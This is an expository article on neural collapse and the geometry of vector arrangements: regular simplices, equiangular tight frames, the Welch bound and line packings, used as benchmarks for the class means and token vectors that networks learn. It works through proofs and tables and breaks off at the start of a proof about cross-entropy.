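# Comparing learned representations with theoretically optimal geometric arrangements

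## Background: the vectors in a network and the discovery of neural collapse

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into a list of numbers, then transforms that list through a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a new list. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. Engineers don't choose the directions of the resulting vectors. For many cases, mathematicians have worked out how far apart a given number of vectors can be in a space of a given dimension. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported that ordinary image classifiers come close to one of these optimal arrangements if training goes on long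 enough, and they named the effect neural collapse. Researchers now measure how far a trained network's vectors are from such an arrangement and try to explain the difference.

### The vectors

In a network that sorts photographs into n classes, the last layer before the output turns each photograph into a vector of d numbers, called the last-layer feature vector. The final weight matrix has one row of d numbers for each class, called the classifier vector of that class. To score a photograph for the class "dog", the network multiplies the feature vector and the dog classifier vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

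Suppose the training set has m photographs of each class. The class mean is the average of the m feature vectors of one class minus the overall mean, which is the average feature vector over all photographs. The n class means and n classifier vectors lie in the same d-dimensional space, so we can compare the two sets with each other and with an ideal arrangement.

Language models contain the same kinds of vectors in larger numbers. They predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats this as classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary. The classifier vectors are then the rows of the final projection matrix, called the language model head. The embedding matrix holds another vector for each token, used on the input side. The rows of both matrices are called token vectors.

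Feature directions are harder to identify, because they need not correspond to rows of any matrix. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a word being plural or an image containing a curve, whereas a last-layer feature vector is the network's whole output at that layer for one example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that many such properties seem to correspond to directions in the network's space. Its example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". If several features are present, the network's vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. The paper treats this as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a fact about all networks, and it offers three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. Researchers therefore have to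 find the feature directions before comparing them with an ideal, a problem that doesn't arise with class means.

### Lengths, angles and the regular simplex

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

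A small example shows why subtracting the overall mean matters. Suppose three classes have the average feature vectors (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). Each pair has inner product 7 and each vector has squared norm 11, so every cosine is 7/11, or about 0.64, and the classes look rather similar. Positive entries like these are typical of the many networks whose last layer outputs no negative numbers, and they confine all the averages to one corner of the space. The overall mean is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3). Subtracting it leaves (4/3, -2/3, -2/3) and the two rearrangements of that vector. Every cosine is then -1/2, which means the vectors are as far apart as three vectors in a plane can be.

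The Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of all the inner products, with the squared norms on the diagonal. It is the natural object to compare because it leaves out the vectors' overall orientation, which is irrelevant here. Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, recall the standard result that two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix only if a rotation or reflection (or, for complex vectors, a unitary transformation) carries one set onto the other. If two networks start training from different random weights, their class means may point in quite different directions, so the coordinates can look unrelated even when the Gram matrices agree.

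Coherence summarizes a set of vectors in a single number, the largest absolute cosine between any two different vectors. *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* (2026) describes it equivalently through the smallest acute angle between the lines along which the vectors lie. Low coherence means that these lines are well spread. Because coherence uses the absolute value, two opposite vectors have the worst possible coherence, 1, since they lie on the same line, even though their cosine is -1 and they point as far apart as two vectors can.

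A regular simplex is a set of n equally long vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal -1/(n-1). With n = 3, the vectors point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, and the cosine is -1/2. With n = 4, they point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, and the cosine is -1/3. The general value follows from the fact that the vectors sum to zero. If n unit vectors all have pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is n + n(n-1)c, which is zero only when c = -1/(n-1).

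| Number of vectors n | Dimensions needed | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | -1 | 180° |
| 3 (triangle) | 2 | -0.500 | 120° |
| 4 (tetrahedron) | 3 | -0.333 | 109.5° |
| 10 | 9 | -0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | 99 | -0.010 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | 999 | -0.001 | 90.1° |

With a thousand classes, the angles between vectors in the ideal arrangement are almost right angles. When classes are of equal size, subtracting the overall mean makes the class means sum to zero, so they form a regular simplex if their lengths are equal and the angles between them are equal. Classifier vectors don't necessarily sum to zero.

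Papers on neural collapse call the regular simplex a simplex equiangular tight frame. Equiangular tight frames are a wider family of arrangements in which unit vectors spread evenly over the space and every pair has the same absolute cosine. Fickus and colleagues define the simplex through that family and give its coherence as 1/(n-1). Under their definition, reversing one of the vectors still leaves a simplex. In a classifier, reversing one class's vector would turn the highest score for that class into the lowest, so papers on neural collapse specify the sign of the cosines as well as their size.

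### The four parts of neural collapse

Neural collapse occurs late in training. In a large network, training error, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, often falls to zero while the loss, the quantity that training reduces, remains above zero. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each example adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. A correctly classified example adds 0.105 if that probability is 90% and 0.010 if it is 99%. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho call this period the terminal phase of training. They observed four related changes during it, which they labelled NC1 to NC4.

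The feature vectors of each class cluster together until they nearly coincide with their average. The class means approach a regular simplex. The classifier vectors line up with the class means, so that the two sets become the same simplex apart from overall scale. Finally, the network's decisions reduce to choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the new example's feature vector.

The last of these, the nearest-mean rule, follows from the others. The squared distance between a feature vector and a class mean equals the sum of their squared norms minus twice their inner product. If all class means have the same length, the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product. If the classifier vectors are also scaled copies of the class means, that class has the highest score too, given bias terms that absorb the overall mean. The other parts do not follow from the rule. In *Optimizer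 choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the rule held in their experiments whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other parts had appeared. Agreement with the rule is therefore weak evidence about the arrangement of the vectors, and a comparison with the simplex has to use norms and angles.

The simplex prediction depends only on the labels. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives the example that a fully collapsed network places images of cars as far from images of trucks as from images of dogs.

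### What the 2020 study measured

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained networks of three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from MNIST, with ten classes of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, with a thousand classes of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training examples. For each design and dataset, they repeated the training with different learning rates, which scale the corrections to the weights. They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training examples) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, longer than many practitioners would have.

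They also measured how the vectors changed during training. The spread of the lengths relative to the average length decreased for both the class means and the classifier vectors, so the vectors in each set tended toward equal length. They then took the cosines of the angles between vectors for all pairs of classes. The variation among the cosines and their average distance from -1/(n-1), the value for the simplex, both tended toward zero, so the angles became more alike and moved toward those of the simplex. Three other quantities also shrank: the difference between the rescaled class means and the rescaled classifier vectors, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and the share of examples that the network classified differently from the nearest-mean rule.

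The regularity surprised the three researchers who found it. As they explained in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), such networks have far more adjustable weights than they need, and engineers keep changing their design, so one might expect each trained network to be different. By then they had repeated the observation with another loss, the mean squared error, on three networks and five datasets, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to cross-entropy.

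In all of these findings, the measures fell during training, but none of the networks reached a perfect simplex. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues followed the 2020 set-up with a small residual network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method that corrects the weights after each small batch of examples. By the end, their measure of the spread within classes had fallen by 99.3% from its value before training. Their measure of distance from the simplex had fallen by only 63.0%, to 0.29, where zero would be a perfect fit, and the mismatch between class means and classifier vectors by 75.1%, to 0.35. They warn that the measures have different scales, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the classes seem to have tightened much more completely than the angles between them approached those of a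 simplex. They add that in runs of finite length the measures typically level off at small values above zero, and that the field has no agreed threshold below which a network counts as collapsed.

Researchers also disagree about how common neural collapse is. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that observations of feature layers in deep networks, and of the visual cortex, do not support it. That paper focuses on the variation within each class, which full collapse would make irrelevant. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what was measured. The 2020 experiments used balanced classes and continued training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The discoverers told AIhub that collapse occurs much more slowly on test images, which are not used in training. A researcher who examines responses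 to new images, or a network whose training stopped earlier, should therefore expect considerable spread within each class.

### More vectors than dimensions

The 2020 experiments never had more classes than the last layer had dimensions. A regular simplex of n vectors needs n-1 dimensions, so, as Wu and Papyan point out, it cannot exist in d dimensions once n exceeds d+1. Language models far exceed that limit, typically representing more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Storing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the work on scaling treats each token as one feature. Overlapping directions interfere with each other. For example, five evenly spaced arrows in a plane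 stand 72 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and a reading along one arrow picks up 31% of whatever is active on the next. Elhage and colleagues argue that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. In their experiments, small networks adopted such overlapping arrangements when the features were sparse enough. When a simplex is impossible, the best arrangement depends on n, d and what counts as well separated.

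### Why measured vectors might miss the optimum

Language models show that a difference between learned and optimal arrangements can have several explanations. Long contexts almost never recur in the training text with a different next word, so most training examples have a single correct answer, much like labelled photographs. On the simplest reading of the theory, a model should therefore place contexts with different next words equally far apart. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis point out that the vectors in real language models instead clearly reflect similarities of meaning and grammar. One possible explanation is incomplete training. In the small artificial languages they studied, vectors grouped by meaning early on and moved toward the simplex only later, if the model had enough capacity and training time.

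The data could also cause measured vectors to miss the optimum. Words differ enormously in frequency, and for classes of unequal size the theory predicts a different arrangement, called the SELI geometry. A measurement error could also produce a gap where none exists. In the example with the cosines of 0.64, the three classes formed a perfect simplex, but failing to subtract the overall mean would have made the deviation look large. Or the simplex may have been the wrong arrangement to expect. It is impossible for the full set of fifty thousand token vectors, and even where there are enough dimensions for it, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of networks that learn modular arithmetic, ties the prediction to tasks whose main goal is the balanced separation of classes.

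## Which arrangement is optimal for a given number of vectors and dimensions

The best arrangement of n vectors in d dimensions depends on which overlaps are harmful. If only positive overlap is harmful, the best arrangement minimizes the largest cosine between any two vectors, and two opposite vectors are an ideal pair. If overlap of either sign is harmful, the best arrangement minimizes the coherence, which is the largest absolute value of the cosine between any two vectors, and two opposite vectors are the worst possible pair. Both criteria depend only on direction, so we can assume that every vector has length 1, which makes the inner product of two vectors equal to their cosine.

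### Signed or absolute cosine

In a collapsed classifier, the classifier vectors point the same way as the class means. Apart from scale and bias, an image of a dog then scores 1 for "dog", and its score for "truck" is the cosine between the dog and truck vectors. The classifier is less likely to mistake the dog for a truck if that cosine is -0.5 than if it is 0.5, so arrangements for classifiers should be compared by the signed cosine rather than its absolute value.

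The absolute cosine matters when the network has to measure how strongly a feature is active. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, takes two features with unit directions u and v, active at strengths a and b. The network's vector is au + bv, and the reading for the first feature is the inner product of this vector with u, which is a + b(u·v). The error b(u·v) is called cross-talk. If a = 1 and b = 2, a cosine of 0.3 gives a reading of 1.6 and a cosine of -0.3 gives 0.4, so the error has size 0.6 in both cases. If u and v are opposite, the reading is a - b, so strengths of 3 and 2 give the same reading as strengths of 1 and 0.

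Work on sparse signals also gives a reason to use the absolute cosine. Suppose at most k of n features are active and we observe only their weighted sum, a vector of d numbers. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2017), in *Packings in real projective spaces*, recall that a standard optimization recovers every such combination exactly if k is at most a certain constant divided by the coherence. Halving the coherence therefore doubles this limit on k.

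Some networks fall between these cases. If a layer replaces negative readings with zero, an opposite pair of features causes no error when only one is active, because the inactive feature's reading of -b becomes zero. The signed cosine is then the better guide for features that rarely occur together. Choosing a standard means making an assumption about how the rest of the network uses the vectors, so researchers should choose one before they calculate a benchmark.

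In a plane, two vectors have the lowest signed cosine at 180 degrees and the lowest absolute cosine at 90 degrees. For three vectors, the regular simplex, with angles of 120 degrees, is best by both standards. Four vectors have the lowest maximum signed cosine, 0, when they point to the corners of a square. But a square contains two opposite pairs, so its coherence (the largest absolute cosine) is 1. The lowest possible coherence for four vectors is 0.707, which they reach at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

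The absolute problem is about lines, since reversing a vector doesn't change the absolute values of its inner products. *Game of Sloanes* (2019) explains that finding the best n lines amounts to finding the best 2n points on a sphere when each point's opposite must also be in the set. This condition usually reduces the smallest angle between points. Eight free points on an ordinary sphere can all be at least 74.9 degrees apart, but the eight points where four lines meet the sphere can be at most 70.5 degrees apart. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996) compared the best known angles with and without the condition for 2 to 55 lines in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc.* and found that they agreed only for 6 and 12 points, so tables of points and tables of lines are not interchangeable.

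### The signed optimum

For n unit vectors, the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. This squared length equals n, from each vector's dot product with itself, plus the cosines of all n(n-1) ordered pairs. The cosines must therefore add up to at least -n, so their average is at least -1/(n-1). The largest cosine is at least the average, so it has the same lower bound. A set reaches this bound only if its vectors sum to zero and all its cosines are equal, which makes the vectors the vertices of a regular simplex.

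A set of n vectors can form a simplex in d dimensions whenever n is at most d+1, and the simplex is then the only optimum apart from rotations and reflections. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) use the same sum of vectors to prove that a cross-entropy-type loss is lowest at the simplex.

An average pairwise cosine of -1/(n-1) is therefore poor evidence of a simplex, because any n unit vectors that sum to zero have that average. For example, the four corners of a square have four pairwise cosines of 0 and two of -1, which average -1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron.

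The smallest achievable value of the largest pairwise cosine jumps when there is one more vector than a simplex allows. Four vectors in three dimensions can have pairwise cosines of -1/3, but for five vectors the smallest achievable largest cosine is 0. Rankin's bound states the general result for n vectors in d dimensions. When n is at least d+2, the largest cosine is at least 0, and arrangements that achieve 0 exist if and only if n is at most 2d.

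To prove the lower limit, take any d+2 of the vectors. There are coefficients, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the vectors zero, because these conditions are d+1 linear equations in d+2 unknowns. Since the coefficients sum to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two sums with positive weights that equal the same vector v. The squared length of v is the inner product of the two sums, which is a positively weighted sum of cosines between vectors on one side and vectors on the other. If all those cosines were negative, v would have a negative squared length, which is impossible, so at least one cosine is 0 or more.

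In d dimensions, the 2d unit vectors that point in both directions along each axis are optimal, with a largest cosine similarity of 0 between any two vectors. They form the corners of an orthoplex, which is an octahedron in three dimensions. Any subset of at least d+2 of these vectors is also optimal for its size.

For n below 2d, other optimal arrangements exist. Six vectors in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair at right angles to it, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. The largest cosine is 0 in both arrangements, but their negative cosines differ. The tetrahedron and pair have six cosines of -1/3 and one of -1, while the two triangles have six of -1/2. Alcala and colleagues quote a classification of all the optima, in which each arrangement splits into mutually perpendicular groups. At least n-d of the groups have one vector more than the number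 of dimensions they span, and any vectors left over are linearly independent.

The benchmark in this range is therefore a single number, a largest cosine of 0. A researcher who compared two learned triangles with the Gram matrix of a tetrahedron and a pair would report a large deviation even though the learned set is optimal. Some optimal arrangements may still have a lower training loss than others.

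No general formula is known for the best arrangement of more than 2d vectors in d dimensions. The best arrangements are spherical codes whose largest cosine is above 0. In a plane, they are regular polygons, with a largest cosine of cos(360°/n) for n vectors. On the ordinary sphere, finding them is called the Tammes problem. *The optimal packing of eight points in the real projective plane* (Mixon and Parshall, 2019) reports that mathematicians had solved this problem only for up to 14 points and for 24. The cases of 13 and 14 required a computer to check more than a billion candidates. Symmetric arrangements are not always optimal. For example, the twenty corners of a dodecahedron are not the best twenty points, and in 2019 nobody had proved which points are.

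In higher dimensions, some highly symmetric arrangements have been proved optimal, such as 240 points in eight dimensions with a largest cosine of 1/2. *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst, 2024) added proofs for 56 points in 20 dimensions, and for 50 and 77 points in 21. For most other combinations of points and dimensions, the benchmark is the best arrangement found so far. *Table of spherical codes* (Cohn, 2024) lists these for up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. That covers a thousand image classes in a layer of at most 32 dimensions, but a language model's vocabulary is too large.

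### The Welch bound

Under the absolute standard, n vectors can all be perpendicular as long as n is at most d, so the best coherence is 0. Once n exceeds d, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the coherence. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, derive the bound from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions.

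1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is 1, so the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is n. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. The vectors lie in d dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most d, which means that at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. None is negative.
3. If d numbers sum to n, their squares sum to at least n²/d, with equality only when each number is n/d.
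4. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, and the rest is the sum of the squared cosines over all n(n-1) ordered pairs.
5. The squared cosines therefore sum to at least n²/d - n, or n(n-d)/d. Dividing by n(n-1) gives an average squared cosine of at least (n-d)/(d(n-1)).

The square root of that average, the root-mean-square cosine, is therefore at least √((n-d)/(d(n-1))). The coherence cannot be lower than this cosine, so it has the same lower bound.

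*Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures* (Haikin, Zamir and Gavish, 2018) states these as separate bounds with separate conditions for equality. A set reaches the root-mean-square form whenever its d eigenvalues are equal. Such a set is a tight frame, which spreads evenly over the space in the sense that the squared inner products of any unit vector with its members add up to n/d. To reach the maximum form, every pair of vectors must also have the same absolute cosine, which makes the set an equiangular tight frame (ETF).

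Four vectors in a plane show how much the forms of the Welch bound can differ. The bound here is √(2/6), or 0.577. The corners of a square have two squared cosines of 1 and four of 0, which average 1/3, so their root-mean-square cosine is 0.577. Vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees have the same root-mean-square cosine, but their coherence is 0.707, while the square's is 1. Two perpendicular vectors, each used twice, also form a tight frame with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.577, but a network with those four classifier vectors could not separate the classes that share a direction. Reaching the root-mean-square form shows that the vectors use all dimensions equally, but gives little information about the closest pair.

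The appropriate measure of optimality depends on the kind of interference. If many features are active at once and their signs are unrelated, the errors partly cancel. With k other features active at equal strength, the expected squared error is k times the average squared cosine, so no arrangement does better than a tight frame when the features are chosen at random. Svozil warns that in the worst case the errors add instead of cancelling. If a single pair of strongly overlapping vectors can cause a failure, coherence is the appropriate measure.

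### When equiangular tight frames exist

For n = d+1, the Welch bound is 1/d, and the regular simplex reaches it. The signed and absolute standards then have the same optimal arrangement, provided that reversed vectors count as equivalent under the absolute standard. With fewer vectors, the optima differ. For ten vectors in 512 dimensions, the signed optimum is -1/9 and the absolute optimum is 0, so a perfect simplex would seem to miss the absolute optimum by 0.111. Subtracting the overall mean removes this discrepancy, because ten class means that sum to zero span at most nine dimensions. The correct d is therefore 9, for which the simplex is optimal by both standards.

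For larger n, ETFs are rare, and an ETF in d dimensions can have at most d(d+1)/2 vectors. Each vector spans a line, which can be represented by the d-by-d matrix that projects onto it. The entrywise inner product of two such matrices is the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. If all these squared cosines are equal and below 1, the matrices are linearly independent. They belong to the space of symmetric d-by-d matrices, which has d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so there can be at most d(d+1)/2 lines.

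Conway, Hardin and Sloane used the same matrices to turn the absolute problem into a signed one. Subtracting the average part, 1/d times the identity matrix, from each matrix places them all on a sphere in d(d+1)/2 - 1 dimensions, where the inner product of two matrices is the squared cosine minus 1/d. The -1/(n-1) limit then gives the Welch bound again. For more than d(d+1)/2 lines, Rankin's bound implies that the largest inner product is at least 0, so the coherence is at least 1/√d. The Welch bound is always below 1/√d when d is at least 2, so that many lines cannot attain it.

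ETFs also have a lower limit on n. Every ETF of n vectors in d dimensions has a Naimark complement, which is an ETF of n vectors in n-d dimensions. The counting limit applies to the complement too, so n must be at most (n-d)(n-d+1)/2. The only exceptions are the simplex, perpendicular sets, and the trivial case of one dimension.

Even between these limits, most sizes have no equiangular tight frame. Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, list further conditions for real vectors, the kind that neural networks normally use. Unless n = 2d, the reciprocal of the Welch bound must be an odd integer, both for the set and for its partner. If n = 2d, then d must be odd and 2d-1 must be a sum of two squares. For small d, the following are the sizes, other than the simplex, that meet these conditions and have known constructions.

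| Dimensions d | Sizes n that pass the counting limits | Sizes for which a real ETF exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 to 10 | none |
| 5 | 9 to 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 to 21 | 16 |
| 7 | 12 to 28 | 14 and 28 |

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that an ETF exists. Real ETFs of the maximum size, d(d+1)/2, exist in 3, 7 and 23 dimensions. The next dimension that the integer condition allows is 47, but Fickus and Mixon report a proof that no such ETF exists there. They also cite proofs that rule out real ETFs of 76 vectors in 19 dimensions and 96 in 20. Their tables also cover complex vectors, for which the size limit is d² and many more ETFs exist, but a complex entry is not a benchmark for a network with real weights. For example, seven vectors in three dimensions can reach the Welch bound only if they are complex.

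### Lines in three dimensions

For six lines through a point in three-dimensional space, the Welch bound is √(3/15), or 0.447. The six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron reach this bound, which can be checked by hand. They run along (0, 1, t), (0, 1, -t), (1, t, 0), (1, -t, 0), (t, 0, 1) and (-t, 0, 1), where t is the golden ratio, 1.618. Each vector has squared length 3.618 and each pair has inner product 1.618 or -1.618, so every absolute cosine is 1.618/3.618, or 0.447.

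For five lines in three dimensions, the Welch bound is √(2/12), or 0.408. No ETF achieves it, because such an ETF would have a partner with five vectors in two dimensions, where the limit is three. Strohmer and Heath give the best possible coherence as 1/√5, or 0.447, the same as for six lines. Removing any one of the icosahedron's six lines leaves an optimal set of five. The angles between them are still equal, but the five vectors are no longer spread evenly over the space, so they don't form a tight frame. Five vectors can form a tight frame with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.408, but at least one pair will have an absolute cosine of 0.447 or more.

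For seven lines, the Welch bound is √(4/18), or 0.471. Because seven exceeds the counting limit of six, the coherence must be at least 1/√3, or 0.577. The three axes and four diagonals of a cube achieve this minimum. The absolute cosine is 0.577 between an axis and a diagonal, 0.333 between two diagonals, and 0 between two axes. The squared cosines of the 21 pairs average 0.222, whose square root is 0.471. The best seven lines therefore meet the root-mean-square form of the Welch bound exactly, but their coherence is 22% above the maximum form.

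| Lines n | Welch bound | Best coherence | Excess over the bound | Status of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% | proved |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.447 | 10% | proved |
| 6 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0% | proved |
| 7 | 0.471 | 0.577 | 22% | proved |
| 8 | 0.488 | 0.648 | 33% | proved |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.669 | 34% | best found in 1996 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.686 | 35% | best found in 1996 |

If a network stored five features in three dimensions with every overlap at 0.447, its coherence would be 10% above the Welch bound, and further training could not lower it because no arrangement of five vectors in three dimensions has lower coherence. The excess falls to zero for six features and rises to 22% for seven. A plot of learned coherence against the Welch bound for networks of different sizes would show this pattern even if every network had found its optimum.

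The optimal arrangement of eight lines in three dimensions, the next case after seven, took more than two decades to prove. Conway and his co-authors found the arrangement numerically in 1996, but the strongest known lower bound on the largest absolute cosine between any two lines was 0.6. Mixon and Parshall proved the arrangement optimal in 2019 with computer assistance. They considered which pairs of lines could be separated by the smallest angle in an optimal arrangement, narrowed the possibilities to 217 patterns, and eliminated all but one. The optimal arrangement has no symmetry other than reversing every vector.

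### Optima without an equiangular tight frame

A set with the lowest possible coherence is called a Grassmannian frame, whether or not it reaches the Welch bound. One exists for every n and d, but finding it can be very difficult. Even for six lines in four dimensions, Fickus, Jasper and Mixon used a computer algebra system to prove that the lowest possible coherence is 1/3, about 5% above the Welch bound of 0.316. All the angles in their optimal set are equal, so equal angles alone do not guarantee that a set reaches the bound.

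For most combinations of vector count and dimension, researchers search numerically. Conway and his co-authors started with random lines and adjusted them to reduce a penalty that grows sharply as two lines approach each other. They made the penalty progressively more sensitive to the closest pair and stopped when the arrangement no longer improved. They repeated this from thousands of random starts, including over 15,000 for eight or more lines in three dimensions. They could not guarantee that the results were optimal but expected them to be hard to improve on. *Constructing Packings in Grassmannian Manifolds* (2007) describes a more flexible numerical method.

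Sloane's *Grassmannian packings* (2023) provides the table that grew out of the 1996 search, which covered up to 55 lines in up to 16 dimensions. Cohn now maintains the table. *Exact Line Packings from Numerical Solutions* (2019) explains that a numerical record establishes only that the best coherence is no higher than the recorded value. The true optimum lies between the record and the strongest proved lower bound. A network that beat the record would improve the table without contradicting any theorem.

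Numerical optima need not be unique. The 1996 search found two different best arrangements of nine lines in three dimensions. For ten lines, it found one in which a line can move within a small range without changing the coherence. Comparing coherences is safe in such cases, but Gram matrices can differ even between equally good arrangements.

The uncertainty is largest for sizes that pass the counting limits but have no ETF. In 2017, Fickus, Jasper and Mixon knew of no improvement on the Welch bound for any such size, so nobody could say how far above the bound the optimum had to be. They proved that some arrangement always comes within a factor of 20√6, or about 49, of the bound. This guarantee is weak, and in fewer than 217 dimensions it rules nothing out, because 49 times the bound is then more than 1, the highest value any arrangement can have.

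For particular sizes, much better constructions exist. For example, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.01497. Its reciprocal is 66.8, which is not an odd integer, so no real ETF of this size exists. But 4,096 is a power of 4, and in any such dimension d there are known constructions of d/2 + 1 mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of d perpendicular vectors where any two vectors from different sets have an absolute cosine of exactly 1/√d. Thirteen of these 2,049 bases together contain more than 50,000 vectors, with a coherence of 1/64, or 0.01563. The optimal coherence therefore lies between 0.01497 and 0.01563, a range of about 4%.

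Even the best arrangement of seven lines in three dimensions has a coherence 22% above the Welch bound, but for these 50,000 token vectors geometry can account for hardly any excess over the bound. Taking 25,000 vectors from the same bases, together with their opposites, gives 50,000 vectors whose largest signed cosine is 1/64, so the signed optimum, which is above 0, is at most 0.01563. The root-mean-square form of the bound is much less demanding at this size, because even random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d.

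### From n and d to the benchmark

The right benchmark depends on the number of vectors, the number of dimensions they can occupy after any mean subtraction, and which signs of overlap are harmful. The table lists the largest cosine for the signed standard and the coherence for the absolute standard, assuming at least two dimensions and at least two vectors.

| Harmful overlap | Number of vectors | Optimal arrangement | Best possible value |
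|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | n ≤ d+1 | Regular simplex | -1/(n-1) |
| Positive only | d+2 ≤ n ≤ 2d | Perpendicular groups, often in many equally good forms | 0 |
| Positive only | n > 2d | Spherical code | cos(360°/n) in a plane; otherwise above 0, from a proof, Cohn's table or a search |
| Either sign | n ≤ d | Perpendicular vectors | 0 |
| Either sign | n = d+1 | Regular simplex, with any vectors reversed | 1/d |
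| Either sign | d+2 ≤ n ≤ d(d+1)/2, and a real ETF exists | ETF | √((n-d)/(d(n-1))) |
| Either sign | d+2 ≤ n ≤ d(d+1)/2, and no real ETF exists | Grassmannian frame | Above the Welch bound; from a proof, Sloane's table or a search |
| Either sign | n > d(d+1)/2 and n > d+1 | Grassmannian frame | At least 1/√d; from a proof, Sloane's table or a search |

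## Checking that training rewards the chosen arrangement

The optima in the previous section depend only on geometry, but training reduces a loss plus, usually, a penalty on large weights. An arrangement is a fair benchmark for a network only if it also minimizes this total for the network's task.

Cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the angles by itself, because it depends on the vectors only through the scores. Beggas (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* that features with different angles can produce the same scores. For example, three classes could have feature vectors and classifier vectors that form the same triangle of unit vectors, 120 degrees apart. Doubling the features along one corner's axis and halving the classifier vectors along it keeps every score the same, but changes the cosines between the features from -0.5 for every pair to -0.76, -0.76 and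 0.14. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If it covers both sets of vectors, it favors the even triangle, because the vectors' squared lengths add up to 6 before the change and 9.4 after it.

### The unconstrained features model

Most proofs about optimal arrangements rely on a simplified model of training called the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in 2020. It drops every layer before the last and treats the feature vectors as free variables. The problem is then to find the nm feature vectors and n classifier vectors that give the lowest total loss. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) gives the usual justification, which is that modern networks have so many weights that they can fit almost any training data, even noise, so they should be able to place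 the features wherever the loss is lowest.

The vectors' length must be limited, because longer vectors would otherwise keep reducing the cross-entropy. Some papers add weight decay on both the features and the classifier vectors. Others fix every length at 1 and divide the scores by a constant τ, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores.

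The optimal arrangement depends on the loss and on whether the classifier has a bias. With cross-entropy and a limit on length, every minimizer is a regular simplex if there are enough dimensions, with or without a bias. Tirer and Bruna proved that squared error also leads to a simplex if the bias is free, but that without a bias, the features of different classes are perpendicular to each other, and so are the classifier vectors. Subtracting the overall mean turns the perpendicular features into a simplex, so the class means still match the usual benchmark, but the classifier vectors match it only if the researcher centers them too. With ten classes, the cosine between uncentered classifier vectors should be 0, so comparing it with the simplex value of -0.111 would show a gap even in a network that had reached the optimum.

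The strength of the penalty also matters. Tirer and Bruna note that squared error without a penalty has infinitely many minimizers, many of them not collapsed, and that gradient descent from a random start typically ends at a non-collapsed one. If the penalty is so strong that n√(mλμ) exceeds 1, where λ and μ are the penalty strengths on the features and the classifier vectors, the loss is lowest when all the vectors are zero.

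### Why cross-entropy leads to a simplex

The proof is short if we assume that all vectors have length 1 and that each feature already equals its class's classifier vector. (Other proofs derive this alignment instead of assuming it.) Write c(j,k) for the cosine between the vectors of classes j and k. The loss for class k is then

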